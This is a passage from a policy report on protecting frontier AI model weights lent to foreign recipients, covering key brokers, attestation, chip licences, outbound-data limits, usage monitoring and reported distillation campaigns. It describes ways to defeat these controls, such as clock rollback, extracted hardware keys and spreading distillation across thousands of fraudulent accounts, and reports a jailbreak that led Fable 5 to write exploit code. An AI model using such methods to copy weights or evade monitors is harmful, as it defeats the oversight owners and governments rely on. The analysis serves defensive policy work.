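The grantor can end access to an encrypted model only if it controls the key broker. NVIDIA's design puts the broker in the customer's data centre, which suits a site without a reliable outside connection. But a broker run by the recipient could keep approving renewals after the grantor had decided to end access, unless its stored policy also expired. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone other than the developer hosts the key service and only software rules protect it, the host can technically decrypt the weights. If Belfield's licensed operators ran their own brokers, each could renew its own access.

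Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three locations for the key service. The most convenient is the developer's account with a cloud company, but an intruder who took over that account could rewrite the rules and release the key. A server owned by the developer avoids this risk, but it needs a secure connection and careful engineering. The service can also run inside a TEE, so the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, as effectively requiring the key service to run in a TEE. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when an approved machine needs it.

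For a revocable grant, the best choice is a key service that the developer controls, whether or not the service runs inside a TEE, because the developer can then refuse a renewal without help from anyone in the recipient's country.

How long each key lasts determines how quickly a refusal to renew takes effect. If the grantor decides to stop just after a renewal, the recipient can continue for almost the whole life of the key. A 24-hour key limits the delay to a day, but a two-day cable failure would then shut down the recipient's service. The grantor can ease this trade-off by renewing keys well before they expire. If the software renews a seven-day key every day, the recipient can operate for at least six days without a connection, and access still ends within seven days of the grantor's decision to stop.

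Expiry also depends on a clock that the recipient cannot change. If the software takes the date from the recipient's server, someone could set the date back and keep using an expired key. Restoring an earlier saved state of the machine might have the same effect. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, lists replayed and rolled-back requests among the ways to extract weights and other restricted information from a model. It describes a layer of enforcement meant to complement attestation, confidential computing, usage quotas and contracts. A machine with no outside connection is the hardest case because it needs its own trustworthy clock.

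### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, published an open specification for this kind of deployment. Its Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a file that identifies a set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. The developer and a custodian, which runs the key service, sign it. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026).

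The manifest lists the measurements of the approved serving software and the hardware evidence a machine must provide. The broker keeps its own record of which manifest the parties approved, because otherwise a recipient could write a more lenient manifest, sign it correctly and present it as the real one. After the key is first released, the software must renew its permission at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

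Most commercial products for confidential AI are designed to protect the customer's data from the provider. For example, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service from the Canadian developer Cohere that is meant to stop Cohere and its cloud suppliers from reading customers' data. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak anything. WCM uses similar hardware to protect the provider's model from the customer, so a recipient's existing "confidential" system may not meet the grantor's needs.

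Siddique tested WCM's release rule with a small example. The broker released a key to software with the approved measurement, then refused to release one when he changed the measurement. But the example used a placeholder key and invented hardware evidence, and it loaded no model weights. The reference software passed all 91 tests in WCM's public test suite, but those tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on AI chips.

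*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and, separately, protected AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. These runs are better evidence that the parts work together, but they do not test them against a recipient who owns the machine and wants to steal the model.

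Siddique acknowledges that users of WCM must still connect the renewal rules to the serving software and find a suitable source of time. He also warns that a Python program can record that it has wiped a key while the key remains in memory. The specification had not reached version 1.0 by September, and OPAQUE called the release a developer preview. A grantor could use the specification to draft conditions for local deployment, but should test the whole system on the recipient's hardware before trusting it with a frontier model.

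If a ministry fine-tunes its copy of the model on its own records, the new weights contain most of the developer's work as well as information from the ministry's files, so leaving them unencrypted would defeat the protection of the original. WCM's tests include the lineage of such derived models. The agreement should also specify who controls the key to the new version when the grant ends, because each side has a legitimate claim to keep it from the other.

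### When the recipient owns the machine

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three parties with reasons to distrust one another: the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the company that runs the computers. In a local deployment, the recipient usually both owns the data and runs the computers. It can decide who enters the building and how long they spend with the machine.

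Physical attacks have defeated some kinds of protected hardware. In a cloud company's data centre, guards and cameras make such attacks harder, and customers normally have no physical access to the computers they rent. A recipient that runs the model on its own machine faces neither obstacle. It can also buy similar equipment to practise on, without risking the machine that holds the model.

An attack that extracts a hardware key could undermine attestation. Help Net Security explains that a valid signature does not show whether the key behind it is authorised or has been extracted by an attacker. A recipient with an extracted key might be able to make an unprotected computer look like an approved one, and the broker would then send that computer the key to the weights. The verifier can reject hardware keys that the manufacturer has withdrawn, but only after someone discovers the theft. A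 grantor can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from individually registered machines, so that a key stolen from another machine of the same type would not work.

The value of the model makes this problem worse. Confidential computing aims to make attacks uneconomic, according to the industry definition that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote. But an attack that costs $5 million could be worthwhile for a government that wants a frontier model, even though it would make little sense to spend that much to steal one company's payroll records.

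Ansari argues that hardware used to enforce AI agreements should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, as in nuclear inspection. That is reasonable for a chip that counts computations, because an inspector who finds a broken seal can start an investigation. It is less helpful for weights, because the recipient may already have copied the model by the time anyone finds the broken seal. The grantor can then only refuse to supply the next model.

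A grantor could keep the machine in a guarded data centre run by someone both sides trust. The recipient would lose some independence, but the data could stay in its country. If the recipient insists on its own building, the grantor could offer an older model whose theft would do less harm.

### Licences and location checks built into chips

Unlike an encryption key, which restricts one model, chip-level controls restrict the machine. Under *offline licensing*, a chip needs a periodically renewed cryptographic licence to work at full speed, but it can check the licence without a constant connection. In one version that Ansari reviews, the chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when the licence expires.

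Another version puts thousands of small switches across the chip. Each switch has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and disables an essential circuit if the allowance reaches zero. Spreading the switches out makes it harder to remove them all. Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would use a separate processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure to supervise the AI chip. This processor could check data going in and out, count computations and enforce different rules as an agreement changed. If someone opened the enclosure, it could erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip. The engineers who proposed FlexHEG are confident that some version can work, but they expect early versions to be less secure and support only simpler rules.

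Location checks are simpler. A server sends a chip a challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

*maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, the distance light travels in half that time, so it cannot be in mainland China. Signals in real networks travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the chip is probably much closer. Someone could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer unless a device near Singapore had the chip's secret key.

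In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga argues that existing chips have the functions needed for this check. A recipient can easily disconnect a chip, but the authorities would be alerted when it stopped responding. He expects faking the locations of thousands of chips to be difficult for anyone except a government with physical access to them.

Ansari rates the mechanisms by how far they are from use. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, while one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

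| Mechanism | What it could do for a grantor | Rating in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspection | Check the site and its equipment | Deployable now |
| Location check by signal delay | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strongly tamper-resistant hardware |
| Renewable licence using attestation | Stop or slow a chip when permission ends | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D to resist a state |
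| Off-switches and offline licensing | Disable a chip without a constant connection | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Enforce detailed rules on a chip's use | Requires R&D |
| Protected AI chips that prove what they ran | Confirm compliance without exposing data | Requires R&D for use in enforcing agreements |

The ratings come from published literature, and Ansari used the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings may therefore lag behind new products such as NVIDIA's rack-scale protection. But most of the difficulty is in resisting an opponent who has the hardware, and greater speed is not evidence that a product can resist one.

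Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the more ambitious mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If work had started when the review appeared in April 2026, the chips would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034. An export control meant to catch smuggling anywhere would have to wait until then, but a grant to a single recipient could begin sooner because only that recipient's machine needs the new chips.

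None of these controls replaces encryption of the weights. A location check can locate the chip but not copies of the model taken from it. A licence can be used to stop the recipient's machine, but stolen weights can run on other chips. Stopping the machine would also stop everything else on it, including the recipient's own models, so a hospital could lose an unrelated service over a dispute about one model. An expiring model key would disable only the model in dispute.

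Hardware security that is good enough to discourage chip smuggling may still be too weak to protect a frontier model. Burga wants security features that have to be removed from each chip separately, so that smugglers would have to repeat the work thousands of times. A thief who extracts a model needs to succeed with only one machine, because the file can then be copied with almost no effort.

Burga proposed letting companies in less trusted countries import 200 H100-equivalent chips a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. This would have amended an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, which has since been rescinded, but a grantor could apply the same principle to models. A recipient with registered machines and verified locations might get a newer model or a longer-lasting key than one without them. Burga advises against relying on hardware security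 features in China or Russia, because determined governments might circumvent them.

### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are very large compared with the text that a model produces. A grantor can use this difference by limiting how much data leaves the system that holds the weights:

*days needed to send the weights out = size of the weights ÷ daily limit*

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,050 GB. With a limit of 10 GB of outgoing data a day, all the weights could be sent out in 105 days, within the 180-day licence. At 0.1 GB a day, this would take 10,500 days, or about 29 years. The licence's 2 billion output tokens take up 8 GB at four bytes each, or about 0.044 GB a day. A limit of 0.1 GB a day would therefore allow more than twice the average daily use while making it impractical to send out the whole model.

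These figures assume that all outgoing data is subject to the limit, that the thief uses the whole allowance every day, and that nobody carries a drive out of the building. They count only text, not images or the extra data that networks add to each message. They also assume no compression. Reducing each parameter to four bits would halve the file, usually with some loss of quality.

| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | Time at 10 GB a day | Time at 0.1 GB a day |
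| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 bytes | 2,100 GB | 210 days | 57 years |
| 1 byte | 1,050 GB | 105 days | 29 years |
| 4 bits | 525 GB | 53 days | 14 years |

A thief willing to accept a much poorer model could compress the weights further. But even if they were compressed tenfold, from 1,050 GB to 105 GB, stealing them would take almost three years at the lower limit of 0.1 GB a day. Larger models would take longer. Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Atlantic Council. At one byte per parameter, stealing its weights would take about 77 years at the same limit.

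The limit works less well when many people share the system. If a million users each receive 50,000 tokens a day, their answers total 200 GB a day, and a limit that high would let a thief send out all the weights in just over five days. The provider would need a separate limit for each user and a way to stop a thief from combining several users' allowances. Running several copies of the model causes a similar problem. If ten sites each had a limit of 0.1 GB a day and each sent out a different tenth of the weights, the whole model would leave in 1,050 days, just under three years.

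Limits on outbound data are even weaker protection for an encrypted local deployment, because the recipient already has the encrypted file and needs only the key. The key is typically 32 bytes, which is too small for any practical limit to stop. Outbound limits are therefore most useful for hosted access, where both the encrypted and readable weights stay behind the provider's own network controls.

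Limits on outgoing data can still help a local deployment if the software erases the key from memory after loading the weights and requests it again only when it restarts. An intruder who got into the software later would then have to extract the weights rather than just the key. The grantor would have to enforce the limits inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) or in a sealed device, because the recipient controls the rest of the network.

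Outbound limits do not prevent distillation, because a data limit cannot tell answers collected for training another model from ordinary work.

### Why deletion is hard to prove

Inspectors can prove that a recipient has kept a model by finding a copy, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that the model was deleted. Suppose a ministry has 1,000 drives and has hidden the model on one. Inspectors who examine 100 drives at random have a 10 per cent chance of choosing that drive. Even if they examine all 1,000, they will miss a copy on another drive that the ministry keeps in a drawer. A drive that holds 1,050 GB can be smaller than a pack of cards, and the ministry could encrypt the file to stop inspectors from recognising it.

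Once every copy of the key is destroyed, any encrypted weights the recipient keeps should be useless. If the system worked as intended, the recipient's staff never had the key, so the grantor does not have to recover it from them. The grantor does have to destroy the copies it controls and make sure that the recipient's TEE erases the one it was using. Old versions of the serving software must also lose access to the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers could otherwise exploit a flaw in a retired version to decrypt the model.

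The grantor can request a signed report from the machine that it has erased the key, but the report shows only that the approved software carried out the instruction. If the recipient unplugs the machine first, the grantor may get no report and then has to rely on the key being lost when the power goes off, or expiring if the machine restarts.

Each recipient should also have a different key. If ten companies have files encrypted with the same key, the grantor cannot destroy it to cut off one company without disrupting the other nine, and a leak of that key exposes every copy. With separate keys, the grantor can end one deployment permanently by destroying its key, or suspend it temporarily by refusing renewals but keeping the key, while the others keep running.

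Destroying the key has no effect on weights that someone copied in readable form while the model was running. The recipient could also store the encrypted file until someone leaks an old copy of the key or finds a way to break the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The risk to the grantor falls as the model ages, though a model trained on classified information could remain sensitive for much longer.

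A contract can impose duties that technology cannot, such as requiring the recipient to list every place where it stored the files, delete its backups, return leased machines and have a senior official sign a statement that no copies remain. A company that makes a false statement could have to pay damages or lose access to later models. However, the contract cannot force a dishonest recipient to reveal a hidden copy, and a court may have little power over a foreign ministry. The duty not to use or pass on any surviving copy should therefore continue after the grant ends.

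Audits make false statements riskier. Auditors can compare equipment serial numbers with the original list, check backup systems, read the key service's logs and look for large transfers on the recipient's network. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but it is labour-intensive and does not provide continuous monitoring. Auditors should start while the model is still in use, because the recipient has a strong incentive to clean up its records at the end of the grant. Regular visits can establish which machines hold the encrypted files and whether anyone has opened the hardware, giving auditors a baseline for the final audit.

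## Monitoring use and detecting copying through outputs

The provider of a hosted model can stop large files from leaving its network, but it has to send answers to the recipient, who can save them and train another model on them. To detect this or any other licence breach, the grantor has to monitor how the recipient uses the model. Recipients have reason to object, because a foreign company that reads their questions may learn their secrets.

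### What the grantor can see

The provider of a hosted model handles every request, but when the model runs on the recipient's machine, the grantor sees only what that machine sends back or what auditors later find on it.

| | Hosted access | Local deployment that renews its key online | Local deployment with no connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Account, payment details, network address | The registered machine, but not the person using it | Local user records, at an audit |
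| Volume | Every request and token | Totals, if the approved software reports them | A counter reading, at an audit |
| Timing | The time of every request | Key renewals, and more if the software reports it | Local logs, at an audit |
| Content | Questions and answers | Nothing, unless the recipient sends it | Local logs, at an audit |
| Tool use | The model's commands and the results it receives | Nothing, unless the recipient sends it | Local logs, at an audit |

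A tool is a program that the model can use, such as one that searches files or runs code. Tools often run on the customer's own computers, so even the provider of a hosted model may not see everything the tools do.

A provider may know which account sent a request but not who wrote it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. The application came from an account that a reseller was sharing among more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom drafted all of it in about an hour. Know-your-customer checks and named users make such sharing less likely but cannot rule it out.

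### From automated flag to audit

A large provider handles too many requests for people to read, so the first check is automatic. A classifier, often a smaller model trained to recognise certain content, scores questions and answers. The provider can block exchanges that score badly or flag them for human review. Separate software compares accounts for shared payment methods, matching prompts or simultaneous bursts of activity. Reviewers then read the flagged exchanges in context and can ask the recipient to explain them. Auditors work more slowly, comparing the logs with the recipient's own records.

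People have to review the flags because misuse is rare, so most flags are false alarms. Suppose the grid company's 2 billion tokens make up 2 million exchanges, 20 of which are misuse. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless exchanges would flag 18 cases of misuse and about 2,000 harmless exchanges. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be misuse. One reviewer could handle the resulting 11 or so flags a day, but a provider with a thousand such customers would need a large department.

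Some misuse cannot be seen in any single exchange. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to play thousands of fake people on dating apps, generating about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play. Anthropic found that no single exchange showed the deception or the payments, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would probably have passed them all.

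Classifiers are also less reliable when the same research can be used for medicine or for harm. Anthropic's biological classifier largely let through research on venoms and toxins, because the company had designed it to block known biological weapons and not novel drug research. Anthropic concluded that in such fields a provider also needs to know the user's identity, institution and earlier activity. A licence with a narrow purpose makes this easier, because an electricity company almost certainly has no good reason to ask about toxins, while a general customer might.

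Reviewers can look back only as far as the logs go. *Open platforms beat power plays* describes a mandatory 30-day retention period for use of Fable and says the sudden change unsettled developers who build on the model. With 30 days of logs, an auditor who arrives on day 180 of the grid company's licence cannot read anything from before day 150. The grantor should audit monthly or keep the logs longer. Records of who used the model, when and how much reveal less than the text of prompts and outputs, so the provider can more easily justify keeping them for the whole licence.

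### How outputs become training data

In distillation, a *student* model learns from the answers of a *teacher* model. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's text when given the same prompt. The most valuable text is often the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer, because the student can learn a method from it as well as a result.

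A developer can also use another company's model to grade answers from its own. It can then use the grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to a question and training favours those that score well. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria.

Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs does not require access to the teacher's weights, so encryption, expiring keys and guarded data centres do not prevent it. The student only approximates its teacher and may be much weaker. It also lacks the teacher's safeguards unless its developer adds new ones.

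CNAS (2026) defines adversarial distillation partly by unauthorised access to US systems. An approved recipient has authorised access, so the definition would not obviously cover a recipient that secretly trained another model on the US model's answers. The recipient's licence should therefore ban this explicitly. The ban needs careful wording because distillation also has legitimate uses. OpenAI, for example, sells tools that let business customers make small custom models from larger ones. The grantor might allow a distilled model that sorts the grid company's fault reports but forbid one that writes software attacks.

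### The campaigns that developers reported

In January 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) cites rebuttals of the early allegations against DeepSeek. The allegations resurfaced in 2026, and that February OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected outputs, according to Just Security.

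Anthropic published its first counts the same month, attributing more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In a June letter to two US senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, it had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. This period overlaps with the one in the letter, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

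Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China, and most of this traffic came through resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen cards or logins. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests to Claude without telling them, passed off Claude's answers as their own models' and saved them for training. SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had logged.

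A licensed recipient could unintentionally help others copy the model. If the grid company's engineers used the model through another firm's app, that firm could save their exchanges and sell them. The licence should require a direct connection or hold any intermediary to the same rules.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June either. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote an outside expert, Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is standard practice. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later named in September.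 Anthropic agrees that distillation is common but objects to the false accounts and the scale, neither of which Tian addresses.

The counts come from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders cannot verify them. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, timing and other metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some of the February cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since its June letter asked Congress to penalise the labs. The evidence that somebody used Claude on this scale through false accounts is fairly strong, but outsiders have to rely more on Anthropic's word about which lab was responsible.

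Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. This is encouraging for vetted access. However, a campaign within a small group of approved partners would look different from one run through thousands of false accounts, and might be harder to recognise.

### What a cap of 2 billion tokens can prevent

Anthropic counts exchanges, while the grid company's licence counts output tokens, so comparing them requires an assumption about the length of an exchange. The table uses 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) and 10,000 tokens, which might suit long reasoning or programming. Each count is a minimum.

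| Campaign reported by Anthropic | Exchanges | Multiple of the cap at 1,000 tokens each | Multiple of the cap at 10,000 tokens each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Moonshot, reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | 1.7 | 17 |
| MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | 13 million | 6.5 | 65 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 0.2 | 2 |
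| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 76 | 755 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 12 | 115 |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 1.7 | 17 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 6 | 61 |

If the cap had applied to each lab as a whole, it would have stopped the largest campaigns quickly. Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. Even at 1,000 tokens each, it would have used the whole 180-day allowance in about 16 hours. But DeepSeek's earlier campaign would have stayed under the cap at either length.

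A cap on each account would have done much less, because the labs spread their use over many accounts. Spread evenly over 45 days and 25,000 accounts, the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter come to about 26 a day per account. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, that is less than half of what the licence allows the average Portuguese engineer. Active accounts probably sent more than this, because Anthropic kept banning some and new ones replaced them. Even so, a cap high enough for engineers to do their work would have missed a lot of this traffic.

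When the recipient is known, the grantor can cap the whole organisation's use, but copying on a smaller scale is still possible. *DistillGuard* (2026) assumes that an attacker can sometimes replicate a model's capabilities with a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars, and that the provider cannot distinguish those queries from legitimate ones. Five thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each would use 5 million tokens, or 0.25 per cent of the grid company's allowance. If the grantor lowered the cap to 5 million tokens to rule this out, each engineer would get about 139 tokens a day, or roughly 100 words.

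Copying a frontier model's broad abilities probably takes far more than a few thousand answers, since several labs collected millions. But the reported totals overstate the amount of training data, because the labs used some of those exchanges to serve their own customers, clean data or help build software.

A cap on output tokens hardly limits grading. If a grade takes 20 tokens, a cap of 2 billion tokens would allow 100 million grades. The grantor could also count input tokens, because the model has to process each answer before grading it.

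The variety of a copier's prompts also matters. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes a copier's query budget, the total number of requests, from its data budget, the number of different prompts it has. A cap on requests restricts only the query budget. A company with a popular chatbot has a huge supply of prompts from its own customers, and those prompts look like ordinary use because ordinary users wrote them.

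### How much ability distillation transfers

The best measurements of the effects of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, come from small models. Javaheri and colleagues distilled open models from other open models and tested them on three sets of maths problems. Reinforcement learning alone almost always improved accuracy more than distillation alone, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best.

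Their explanation is that distillation brings more problems within the student's reach. If a student solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 100 is:

*1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87*

Reinforcement learning builds on the student model's correct attempts, so it has nothing to build on if the student never solves the problem. A copier with plenty of computing power may therefore need the teacher's answers mainly as a starting point, which would make a cap less effective.

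The same researchers tested a defence that alters the teacher's answers to make them worse training material. It worked when they measured the student straight after distillation. But after they added reinforcement learning, the defence's low and medium settings made almost no difference to the student, even though these settings cut the teacher's performance by 10 and 30 per cent respectively. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

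They also tested showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on material derived from summaries improved about as much as those trained on full reasoning traces. Anthropic says that summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training. That may be true if the copier stops after distillation, but apparently not if the copier goes on to use reinforcement learning. *DistillGuard* likewise finds that defences that only change the outputs are generally insufficient.

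These results show that outputs can help a capable copier, but not how close a copier could get to a frontier model. Javaheri and colleagues put no model larger than 3 billion parameters through both stages, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Maths problems are also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, so the results may not carry over to tasks such as finding a new flaw in a power station's software.

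The companies' claims go further than the published measurements. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in reasoning, coding and long tasks from fewer exchanges than the labs collected. It also says a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. It gives no figures for either claim. If the second claim is right, it matters a great deal for licensing, because blocking cyber questions would not stop a distilled model from gaining cyber ability through exchanges about general reasoning.

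In February Anthropic also said that the Chinese labs' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Nobody outside Alibaba knows how good its Qwen models would have been without Claude. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, described some of the labs' own engineering to the House committee on China, including a Moonshot design that uses much less computing power to handle very long documents and Alibaba's work on compressing models. Labs can't learn such designs from another model's maths answers, though Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for research on model design.

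### What the provider learns about the recipient

Anthropic's September report inadvertently shows why a recipient might object to being monitored. When Chinese labs forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic received footage data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu that a user was analysing to track one person. It also received internal code and working credentials from major Chinese companies, and credentials for a Russian government database. It published descriptions of all of these. Separately, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

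Many of the people involved were evading Anthropic's rules or did not know they were using its model, whereas a licensed recipient could negotiate limits on what the provider reads. But if the provider keeps readable logs, it could search the Portuguese grid company's logs in the same way, and anyone who stole them would learn about unrepaired flaws in the network.

The provider may also have promised to report what it finds. When Lutnick lifted the June controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed "to inform the US government of any malicious activity", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). If an engineer at an electricity company in an allied country built a working attack to confirm a flaw in her own network, a classifier could easily flag her work as malicious. If the provider then reported her, American officials might learn of the weakness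 in the ally's grid before the company had repaired it.

Anthropic argues that AI providers can see threats that governments cannot, and that sharing this information gives governments time to act. This is a strong argument when the threat is a biological weapons programme, but a foreign ministry would take it to mean that the provider works like an intelligence service.

### Keeping content away from the provider

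A recipient could propose arrangements that hide some of its exchanges. There is little direct evidence on how much these arrangements would weaken detection, but the campaigns that Anthropic caught suggest which signals would disappear.

**Local logs with agreed audits.** The recipient stores the text of prompts and outputs in its own country, the provider deletes its copy, and auditors read samples on agreed dates. Each log entry can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, and the recipient can send the grantor the latest fingerprint every day, so that the grantor can detect later changes to old entries. The fingerprints cannot reveal an exchange that was never logged, so under local deployment the grantor also needs attestation that the approved logging software is running.

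Sampling finds bulk copying much more easily than rare misuse. If a quarter of the log consists of repetitive training prompts, an auditor who reads 20 exchanges at random will almost certainly see some. If only 20 exchanges out of 2 million are misuse, an auditor who reads 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. Audits also come late, so a recipient could collect the answers in the first week and finish training a student model before the auditor's first visit.

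**Aggregate reporting.** The provider keeps counts by user, hour and broad type of task, but no text. These counts are enough to enforce the cap and would reveal unusual patterns, such as 50 engineers all working at three in the morning. But the provider could not tell 50,000 questions about control software from 50,000 prompts written to train another model. This gap is similar to the one left by zero-data-retention arrangements, under which the provider does not store a customer's exchanges. Anthropic lists abuse of those arrangements among the ways that state-linked researchers evaded its controls.

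A third-party monitor, such as Portugal's cybersecurity authority or a company both sides trust, could read the text and send the grantor only confirmed breaches. This preserves human review, but the monitor would see only one customer's use, while the provider sees every customer's. Anthropic identified distillation campaigns by noticing the same patterns across hundreds or thousands of accounts. Music Business Worldwide notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, and a monitor would need to receive that information too. A national authority might also hesitate to report its own government, so a ministry's monitor should probably be from another country.

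**Confidential computing.** If the provider's classifier ran inside the protected hardware, the provider would receive only alerts. The recipient would want to inspect the classifier first to make sure it exports nothing else. That would slow down updates, which matters because labs change tactics quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Human reviewers would also have no text to read unless the recipient agreed to unlock the flagged exchange. Only about one flag in a hundred is likely to be correct, so the grantor could hardly end access because of an alert alone.

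For the grid company, splitting the records between the provider and the Portuguese monitor would work better than giving them all to one party. The provider could keep identities, volumes and times for 180 days and run its classifier inside protected hardware. The monitor could hold the text for the same period and review each flag within about a day. The monitor would tell the provider whether there had been a breach without revealing the flaw the engineer had found, and the provider could send the monitor warning signs from other customers. The provider could no longer search the text for patterns nobody had anticipated. That loss is tolerable with 200 named engineers at a company the grantor has vetted, but much less so with a recipient whose ownership or purpose is in doubt.

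## Suspending, withdrawing and restoring access

When monitoring finds a breach, or a model proves riskier than the grantor thought, the grantor has to decide how much access to end and how fast. The US government made that decision twice within days. It first had Anthropic cut off one South Korean company. It then imposed export controls, and in June 2026 Anthropic cut off every customer of two models.

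### One recipient: SK Telecom

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, was one of roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in early June, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. US officials suspected it of ties to China. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, which draws on reporting by Wired, says the White House told Anthropic to end the company's access and Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom denied any Chinese connection. Its parent group has large business interests in China and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009.

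Anthropic could cut off SK Telecom quickly because it had admitted the company by name and could end its access without affecting anyone else's. But Anthropic lost goodwill in Washington over the episode. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including SK Telecom. By the same account, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released its next models.

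### The shutdown of 12 June

Those models came out on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards and passed most hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. News reports often call both Mythos 5 and April's Mythos Preview "Mythos", which makes the shutdown look more complete than it was. Some Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview after Anthropic withdrew the two June models, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

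Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. Its researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

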